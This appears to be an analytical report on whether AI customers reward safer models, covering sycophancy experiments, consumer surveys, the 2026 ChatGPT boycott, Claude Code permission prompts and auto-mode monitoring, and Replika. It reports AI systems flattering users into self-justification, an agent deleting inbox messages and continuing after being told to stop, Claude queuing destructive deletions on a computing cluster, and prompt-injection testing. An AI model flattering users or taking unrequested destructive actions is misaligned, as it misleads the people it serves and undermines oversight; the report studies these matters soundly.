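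Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants each talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

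The imagined quarrels produced larger effects. Participants' letters to the other person showed the same pattern, with 75% apologising or admitting fault after a critical reply but only 50% after a flattering one. Participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but it did not sway them more.

People nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The differences were modest, about 0.5 and 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues asked whether people intended to use the chatbot again but did not observe whether they did.

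The comparison also made flattery look good because the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Most people would rather hear approval than condemnation, and a sensible adviser doesn't automatically offer either. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

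In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Flattery is therefore popular even when a neutral chatbot is available, but the 45% who chose another chatbot are a large market for a provider that wants to serve them.

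Whether users notice flattery depends partly on whether anyone asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants who rated chatbots for sycophancy easily identified the flattering ones. Novices working on technical problems in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) mostly failed to notice the flattery. Some blamed themselves. One thought the flattering chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because they hadn't asked it open-ended questions. Another brought a mistaken theory to the less flattering chatbot and later rated it unreliable because it had disagreed. As a group, though, the novices rated the less flattering chatbot higher for alternative ideas, engagement and their own improvement. Users are more likely to appreciate honest criticism when a task lets them see whether they are making progress.

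*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about ChatGPT's flattery in about 9.5% of the user discussions it analysed, while other users welcomed the flattery as emotional support. Users who object can have an effect, as they did with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But a provider that relies on ratings from single conversations will mostly hear from people who have not yet noticed a problem.

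### Markets in which a purchase hurts a stranger

When flattery keeps someone from apologizing, it also harms the person who should have received the apology. Economists have tested how much buyers care about such outsiders by setting up markets in which products differ only in what they cost and whether they harm an outsider.

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, created a market with firms, consumers and bystanders who took no part in trade. Firms could make a product that cost a bystander 60 units of money, or a harmless one that cost 10 units more to produce. Both were worth the same to the consumer. The experimenters paid participants real money based on the outcome.

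In Switzerland, the harmless product had a little under half of the market and sold at a higher price. It continued to sell when sellers faced stronger competition and consumers had poorer information. In China, its share was below a fifth, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others in decisions outside a market. In both countries, consumers in the market showed less concern for bystanders than people who made a comparable choice on their own.

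A consumer who pays 10 units to spare a bystander a loss of 60 needs to value the bystander's loss at only about 17% of their own, compared with about 27% in the earlier example of two AI models. In more than half of Swiss purchases, consumers did not show even that much concern, although some may have had no harmless product to choose. Concern for outsiders can therefore support a substantial market for safer products, but it cannot be relied on to make most buyers switch.

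In *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), participants could take €10 and let a laboratory mouse die, or give up the money and save it. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have been killed. When people decided alone, 46% took the money. In a market where one buyer and one seller bargained over how to split €20, and a trade killed the mouse, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. With several buyers and sellers, 76% did.

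The comparison is flawed because people in the markets could trade repeatedly, while those deciding alone chose once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found that repetition could produce a similar decline without a market. Repetition may matter for AI too, since a company that has accepted a small risk to outsiders faces the same choice at each renewal.

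People in markets can also excuse a harmful deal by saying that if they turn it down, someone else will take it. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) found that people acted on this excuse when no social norm treated the selfish choice as immoral. When such a norm existed, knowing that someone else could take the deal made no clear difference. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech put people into groups of eight, in which all eight mice died if even one member took the money. More people took it than when each decided the fate of a single mouse, largely because they expected their own refusal to change nothing.

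AI buyers probably have weaker reasons for restraint than these participants did. A consumer in the Swiss market knew that the cheap product would take 60 units from somebody. A company choosing a model with weaker safeguards sees, at most, a small change in the chance of harm to people it will never meet, and the more permissive model may also do its work better. The manager making the choice is spending an employer's money and has to justify the extra cost of a safer model. On the other hand, laboratory stakes are small, and a large company has a reputation to protect.

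AI buyers can also easily use the replacement excuse, since one customer's order rarely decides what a provider builds. Bartling and Özdemir's results suggest that the excuse should be weakest where a clear norm exists, such as the norm against helping someone make a biological weapon. There is no comparable norm for how many false alarms a company should tolerate to make such help harder to get.

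## What surveys and sales data show about buyers' wishes

Buyers in a laboratory market can choose only from the products an experimenter gives them. Surveys of AI users also cover price, speed, accuracy and other things people consider when choosing a chatbot, and sales figures show whether people act on what they say.

### What users complain about

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025, recruiting them mainly through Reddit and professional networks. Most used AI daily, and many were programmers or students. When asked for the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots, 170 people answered. False statements came first, with 38 answers (22%). Censorship, which included refusals of harmless requests and blocks on creative writing, came second with 26 (15%). Only five people complained of flattery.

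Awan and colleagues treat the top two complaints, false statements and censorship, as a trade-off in which tighter filters would reduce the first and increase the second. This is only partly convincing, because a filter that blocks questions about weapons doesn't make a model's citations more accurate. The two complaints do conflict when a model declines to answer because it doesn't know. In the earlier experiment on such replies, people preferred a made-up answer to an honest refusal, so users who complain about false statements may still reward the ones they don't notice.

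Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only service whose users rated content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, at 3.69 on a five-point scale. Awan and colleagues conclude that some buyers want a permissive model. That is plausible, but the rating comes from only 26 people, and they were asked how much the policy mattered, not whether they wanted it looser. Grok users rated their satisfaction at 3.50, lower than the 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for ChatGPT, even though those two services drew a disproportionate share of the censorship complaints. Only 4 of 27 Grok users paid for an individual plan.

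Unhappy users can leave easily. Of 170 people who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two services in the past six months, and 53% had used at least three.

### What users say they would pay for

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users nationwide. Zou works for Profound, an AI marketing company. About four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only 43% regularly used different assistants for different tasks. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7%, Microsoft's Copilot for 4% and Grok for 2%.

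These shares do not follow trust. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher, and 66% put it above Gemini. But many of them had chosen to use Claude, which may explain part of its lead. Claude was among the three most trusted services for 76% of its users but only 41% of people who knew of it without using it. Either using Claude builds trust or people who already trust it are more likely to use it, and a single survey can't separate the two. Claude did best in coding, where it was the main tool for a third of users, so capability probably explains much of its appeal.

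Zou also estimated what privacy is worth to users. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions and could also decline both. The plans differed in monthly price, in whether human reviewers read conversations, in whether the provider trained its model on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. Because price and features varied independently, Zou could estimate the effect of each. A promise of no human review made people 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, while each extra dollar per month made them about 1 point less likely. By that ratio, the promise would offset a price increase of about $11 a month.

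| Feature of the plan | Value to users per month | Choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Lower price | – | 38% |

All three features protect the buyer. None of the plans offered to protect other people, for example by refusing dangerous requests more often, so the experiment did not measure how much users would pay for that kind of safety. The feature users valued most may make that protection harder to provide, because a provider that suspects misuse often needs a person to read the conversation. When companies raised a similar objection to Fable 5's stored logs, Anthropic arranged for alerts to go to the customers' own staff, but consumers have no staff to receive them. Zou's participants might have accepted human review of only the conversations a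 filter had flagged, but the plans did not include that option.

The participants' money was also imaginary. More than 80% of the users in the survey said they were concerned about how providers use their conversations, yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou attributes much of the gap to ignorance, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used 0.34 more protective tools, out of five, than otherwise similar users who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using only 0.17 more tools. But people who want to protect themselves are also more likely to look up the policy, so telling everyone about it might change behavior less than these figures suggest.

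### What the public says about slower and safer AI

Polls consistently find that Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in September 2026 said it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. The figures were similar in February, at 63% and 2%, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would slow AI's development but not stop it.

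Most people also choose caution when a question mentions that it has drawbacks. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of respondents in a Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a Harris poll, just 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly if that meant making mistakes along the way, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). In August 2026, 59% favoured strict regulation and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

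People still buy and use AI heavily. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), an analysis for the app-data company Sensor Tower, put ChatGPT's app at a billion monthly users worldwide in May 2026. The Rutgers survey found worry among daily users too, so the difference is not simply between users and non-users. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, and noted that young people had become more negative despite adopting AI.

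In the earlier example of two AI models, the riskier model A was better for its buyer but worse for people as a whole. Someone could sensibly, and without hypocrisy, vote for a law that moves everyone to the safer model B and buy A until it passes, because buying B alone would not stop others from using A. People mostly answer the polls as voters, and the drawback they are asked to accept is a setback to national progress, which is easier to accept than a higher bill or a refused request.

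People may also have worries that no purchase can address. About eight in ten of Labow's respondents wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers, but switching from ChatGPT to Gemini won't protect anyone's job. Even people who worry about dangerous models can't easily tell which provider tests more carefully. The polls are therefore weak evidence that a stricter model would sell, though they are good evidence that the public would support stricter rules.

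### The boycott of ChatGPT

In early 2026, many consumers rewarded a provider for keeping a restriction. On 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply the US military, hours after the government had cut off Anthropic for refusing to allow every lawful use of its models. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites Sensor Tower estimates that US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on 28 February than on the day before. One-star reviews rose 775%. US downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 37% on the 27th and another 51% on the 28th, when it became the top app in Apple's US store. On 2 March, Claude passed ChatGPT in total US downloads.

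A 295% rise means that for every 100 uninstalls on Friday there were 395 on Saturday. Readers cannot tell from the percentage alone how many users left. Suppose an app has 50 million American users, of whom 20,000 uninstall it on a normal day. A 295% rise would bring that to 79,000, an extra loss of 59,000 people, or about 0.1% of users. If uninstalls then stayed at three times the normal level for a month, the app would lose an extra 1.2 million people, or 2.4%. The size of the first jump therefore matters much less than how long the higher rate lasts.

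A day-over-day change also depends on whether the first day was typical. Lee's comparison with a longer period is more reliable. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged 200% above their level over the previous 30 days. But deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can return or keep using the website. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but Lee put them only 2% below the previous week, so some of the decline was probably the usual weekend drop.

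Anthropic was already gaining popularity for other reasons. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and had stayed in the top ten since. Sensor Tower's figures fit this poorly, since they put Claude more than 20 places below the top on 22 February. If they are right, the effect of the advertising had partly worn off before the dispute peaked. Google's Gemini offers a rough comparison, because Google took no part in the negotiations. Its US downloads rose 9% over the same two days, far less than Claude's. The dispute probably caused most of Claude's sudden rise, given the timing and the size of the difference.

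QuitGPT, the campaign to abandon ChatGPT, is harder to measure. It claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* notes that this included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Most of those who left were free users, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, although many paying subscribers cancelled too. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses some advertising revenue and some standing with investors, but saves on computing.

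The boycott is still the best evidence that consumers can push a provider towards restraint. The restriction at stake protected other people, and those who switched gained nothing for themselves from Anthropic's refusal. However, they gave up little, because Claude was a strong product with a free version. Many were reacting as much to OpenAI's conduct as to its contract, which chief executive Sam Altman said contained the same core limits that Anthropic had demanded. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that some cited OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political fund. Buyers can also reward a refusal that makes headlines for days much more easily than a better classifier or longer testing.

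### How long the shift lasted

In Huang's later count, Claude led ChatGPT in US downloads only from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT led every day after that, though by much less than before. ChatGPT uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about 200% above average, so anger at OpenAI lasted longer than Claude's lead.

Claude kept most of its new users, or replaced them. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), the marketing agency Momentic's compilation of Similarweb web-traffic estimates, shows worldwide visits to Claude rising from 290 million in February to 614 million in March, 824 million in April and 1.25 billion in October. The measurement company Comscore separately found that Claude's US desktop visitors rose 130% from February to March (PPC Land, 2026).

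The table gives Momentic's figures for each service's share of web visits to the seven largest chatbots.

| | October 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.1% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 14.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 2.3% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

ChatGPT's share fell 8.6 points in the three months to January, before the military deal, and 9.8 points in the three months to April, so its decline barely sped up. Gemini took the earlier losses, while Claude, whose share had not moved since October, took more than half of the later ones. App data also show the earlier decline. Fortune (2026) reported in February that ChatGPT's share of the app market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year, according to the research company Apptopia.

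ChatGPT's monthly web visits stayed between 5.35 billion and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026, so its share fell mostly because Claude and Gemini grew.

Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of the worldwide market for AI assistants at 46.4% at the end of May, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at about 10.3% (Fortune, 2026). In the United States, where the boycott was centred, Huang put Claude's share at nearly 14%, up from 4.4% a year earlier. In Zou's June survey, 34% of American AI users had used Claude in the past month, but only 7% relied on it for most tasks.

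Some of Claude's new users paid for it. Its revenue from phone apps rose from $7.5 million in January to $97.2 million in July, while ChatGPT's rose 28% to $312.2 million, according to estimates by the research company AppMagic in 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026). The boycott does not account for all of this growth. Anthropic's advertising spending in the first quarter was almost 13 times its level a year earlier, by Huang's figures. Claude can also grow quickly without a moral controversy. Its visits rose by 241 million in October 2026, after Anthropic released three new models, compared with a rise of 324 million in March.

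### What is known about companies

App downloads reveal little about corporate customers, who account for most of Anthropic's revenue. Employees usually have to use whatever their employer bought, regardless of what they think of the provider's policies. In Zou's survey, 79% of users on paid ChatGPT plans paid for the plan themselves, compared with 67% for Claude and only 28% for Copilot. The rest used a plan from their employer or school.

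Companies had begun to favour Anthropic well before the military dispute. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the corporate market. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution. Most of the organisations used several models, so they too could easily shift work between providers. Axios attributed Claude's momentum with companies in early 2026 to a series of business products.

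Developers also spread their work across many providers. Axios also cited February usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many providers' models. Twelve models ranked ahead of OpenAI's, the most used came from the Chinese company MiniMax, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fifth. These developers are not typical of large companies. The ranking also can't show how they reacted to OpenAI's deal, because most of the month had passed before it.

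In June, Fortune reported that companies were starting to count what they spent on AI. In August, 凤凰网 cited test results in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 at less than half the estimated cost per unit of text. A company that switched from Fable 5 to Sol that month may have done so only for the lower price, whatever it thought of the safeguards.

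## What usage records show about the freedom buyers give AI agents

Usage records from coding agents show what buyers think of a safeguard more clearly than sales figures do. Many of these agents ask for the user's approval before acting. Users can turn off most of these requests, and the provider can count how many users do.

### How an agent asks for permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it stopped by default before each edit or command, showed the user the proposed action, and waited for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid these prompts. A sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, but the user has to configure it for each new capability. A setting named "dangerously-skip-permissions" takes no effort and turns off every prompt.

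Users can also write rules that approve a type of command in advance. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had done so by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rules can allow much more than they seem to. Someone who approves all Python commands has approved anything a Python program can do, including deleting files.

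*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that approval prompts show the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, whatever the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the cases, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only sessions that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

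### What prompts cost and what they catch

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

Anthropic also had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The participants weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at risk, so developers at work may well refuse more often. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline, though, since the stakes were equally low throughout each session.

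A rough calculation shows why someone might turn the prompts off. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and spends 8 seconds on each. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a similar pace in an experiment, where people took 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts. The developer loses about 13 minutes a day, worth $13.33 at $60 an hour. Suppose also that one command in 10,000 is destructive and costs the employer $2,000 to repair. A destructive command then comes up once every 100 working days on average, so the expected damage without any review is $20 a day.

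| Way of working | Cost of review per day | Expected damage per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review that catches everything | $13.33 | $0 | $13.33 |
| Review that catches 13.6% | $13.33 | $17.28 | $30.61 |
| No prompts | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Automatic check that catches 89% | about $0 | $2.20 | $2.20 |

Careful review is worth its cost here, but inattentive review is worse than none. At the testers' catch rate, the prompts save more than they cost only if the accident costs more than about $9,800. If the accident also cost the employer's customers $10,000, even inattentive review would be worthwhile overall, but the employer would still save money by turning it off because most of the loss would fall on its customers.

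### Whether experienced users are careless

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people give Claude Code more freedom as they use it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

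That is probably true of some of them, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by declining one, so they have less need to interrupt. An automatically approved turn may also contain dozens of actions, so a user who interrupts more turns may still be checking fewer actions. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

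Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About 65% had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

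Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who give agents more freedom compensate with other precautions, and found none. Those developers were more likely to approve actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than others. Reviewing code doesn't catch every problem, because an agent can leak a password while producing flawless code. Yet developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

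In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, who could give more than one answer. 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. About a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

The review of finished code may weaken too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' contributions to open-source projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient toward all code. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the approvals, and Yu and colleagues did not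 measure code quality directly.

Experienced users supervise their agents mainly to get the work done properly. There is little evidence that they have replaced the safety check they dropped.

### Automatic approval

Anthropic released a preview of another option, auto mode, in March 2026, and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans that August. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because developers can normally review and undo the edits. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they can go ahead. Like Anthropic's filter for weapons requests, it works in two stages, with a slower second check of whatever the first one flags.

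The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to approve something dangerous. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude goes back to asking the user for approval.

Customers had wanted something like auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer stories, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who had started building his own version. His colleagues hated the permission prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. Many users elsewhere had skipped them anyway, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts turned off.

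Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. Customer pressure seems to have replaced a weak safeguard with a stronger one for the average user, though the change may be a loss for a careful user. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Its slower second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

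Another of Anthropic's comparisons doesn't by itself show that auto mode is safer, because people choose the mode to suit the job. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure, where mistakes do the most damage. If others do the same, manual sessions would look worse even if human reviewers were as good as auto mode at stopping harmful actions.

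There is less outside evidence, and it is more mixed. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which an earlier version of auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Some of these failures were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check, but it also missed 70% of the excessive actions it did check. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he asked for more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. In a test Anthropic commissioned, all 720 such attacks on its newest models failed.

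A better check can also encourage people to hand over more to agents. The testers missed about 86% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%, so agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode for the same number to get through. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, but that doesn't mean it does nine times as much work. Team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so greater use has probably not cancelled out the improvement.

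### OpenClaw and agents with wide access

OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the developer Peter Steinberger, connects to thousands of other applications and acts in them on the user's behalf. TechTarget reported that researchers at the security company Bitsight found 679 copies open to the public internet on 27 January 2026 and had found 31,674 by 8 February. The count includes only copies that their owners had left exposed, so it reflects owners' carelessness as well as OpenClaw's popularity.

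Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* reports that OpenClaw came with authentication turned off and that its marketplace contained more than 800 malicious add-ons. Adversa sells AI security, but other sources also describe serious problems. *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that more than 1,800 exposed copies leaked keys, credentials and other sensitive data.

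Telling an agent to be careful is not enough, because the model can fail to follow the instruction. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. The software around the model enforces permission prompts, so they don't depend on the model following an instruction.

Many employers resisted OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report that a Meta executive told his team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun also banned it, according to OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). The Slashdot article adds that OpenAI hired Steinberger, and that OpenClaw was to remain open source with a foundation's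 support.

These bans show that "the buyer" can mean both an employee and an employer, who want different things. The employee wants the time a powerful agent saves, while the employer suffers the consequences of a leak. Administrators who can control what runs on company machines will often be stricter than the employees who use them. Adversa expects employees to find ways around the bans, and no provider can withdraw a program that anyone may copy.

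### What people say they would delegate

Outside software, people are more hesitant about full automation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI to do. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers, "none" in 16%, and something in between in the rest. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication tasks, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support. They trusted an AI agent working alone less than a human worker or a human working with AI.

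Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of important decisions. One participant wanted an AI to schedule appointments but ask before confirming them. Yet when participants described in their own words how the AI should do a task, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of final control. Other participants may have assumed they would have that control.

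People can keep the final say over an agent's actions and still block few of them. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, including seven unrequested ones such as reading private messages. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. Another group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and blocked 40% of all unrequested actions. Some of those approvals were probably sensible, since a traveller may be glad of an offer of $12 travel insurance. Participants felt firmly in control regardless of how much they let through.

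### Who pays when an agent errs

Much of the damage a coding agent causes falls on the customer who gave it freedom, so customers have reason to want better checks as well as fewer prompts. They are like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, which paid for safety because they bore the cost of accidents. This helps explain why customer demand led to auto mode and not just an easier way to turn the prompts off.

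An agent's mistakes can also harm people other than its user. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Some customers add their own protections where an error would affect someone else. At the healthcare company Garner Health, the platform manager set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails.

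Not everyone takes such care. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action covered, they reported approving agents' requests without close review more often than other developers did.

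## Consumer protests that restored or changed AI models

Developers who disliked Claude Code's permission prompts could turn them off, but chatbot users who dislike a provider's change to a model can only complain or leave. Three times between 2023 and 2025, users complained loudly and the provider reversed a change at least in part, but a fourth protest in 2026 failed.

### Replika's erotic role-play

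The American company Luka makes Replika, an app in which users create a chatbot companion. In early 2023, Luka counted 2 million Replika users, of whom 250,000 paid, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, a Reuters feature in Prothom Alo. Paying users could make the chatbot a romantic partner and exchange sexual messages with it. In early February, Luka removed sexual role-play worldwide without warning, and chatbots that had taken part in it began to change the subject.

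Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. According to the order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the app did not check ages, gave children "utterly inappropriate replies", and did not block users who said they were underage. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treats the removal as a response to this order. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied any connection and said she had wanted to set safety standards herself. The timing suggests that the order mattered, but it covered only Italy, so Luka went further than required.

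Some customers had wanted limits too. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) describes users, some of them underage, who continued to receive sexual advances after rejecting them. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) quotes a review in which a user complained that Replika kept sexualizing them after they said they were a minor. The Italian order cites similar reviews, so some customers' complaints may have helped cause the restriction that others protested.

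De Freitas and colleagues measured the protest in Reddit forums about Replika. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Because posting increased overall, the share of negative posts rose by only about 11 percentage points, compared with a slight fall over the same weeks of 2022. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The 12,793 posts in the study came from 3,784 accounts, equivalent to 0.2% of Replika's users or 1.5% of its paying users. People who join a forum about their companion are probably more attached to it than most users are, and the researchers don't claim they are typical.

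On 24 March, about seven weeks after the removal, Kuyda let users switch back, but only if they had joined before 1 February. Tong quotes her in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* as saying that the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Luka may also have had a financial motive. Replika's former head of AI told Reuters that the company had encouraged sexual content once it saw that this could increase subscriptions, though Kuyda disputed that it had lured users with promises of sex. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* notes that some paying users reported refunds after the removal.

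Luka restored a product that many adults had paid for, but it also loosened a safeguard. It lifted the restriction for customers who had joined before a cut-off date and kept it for new customers, who had no existing relationship with a chatbot to lose. Since the app had not checked ages before February, an account from January didn't show that its owner was an adult. Luka had introduced stronger age checks by the time it restored the product, but the Italian regulator still found them deficient when it fined the company €5 million in May 2025, as Garante privacy's *AI* reports. Luka appealed.

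### The flattering update of April 2025

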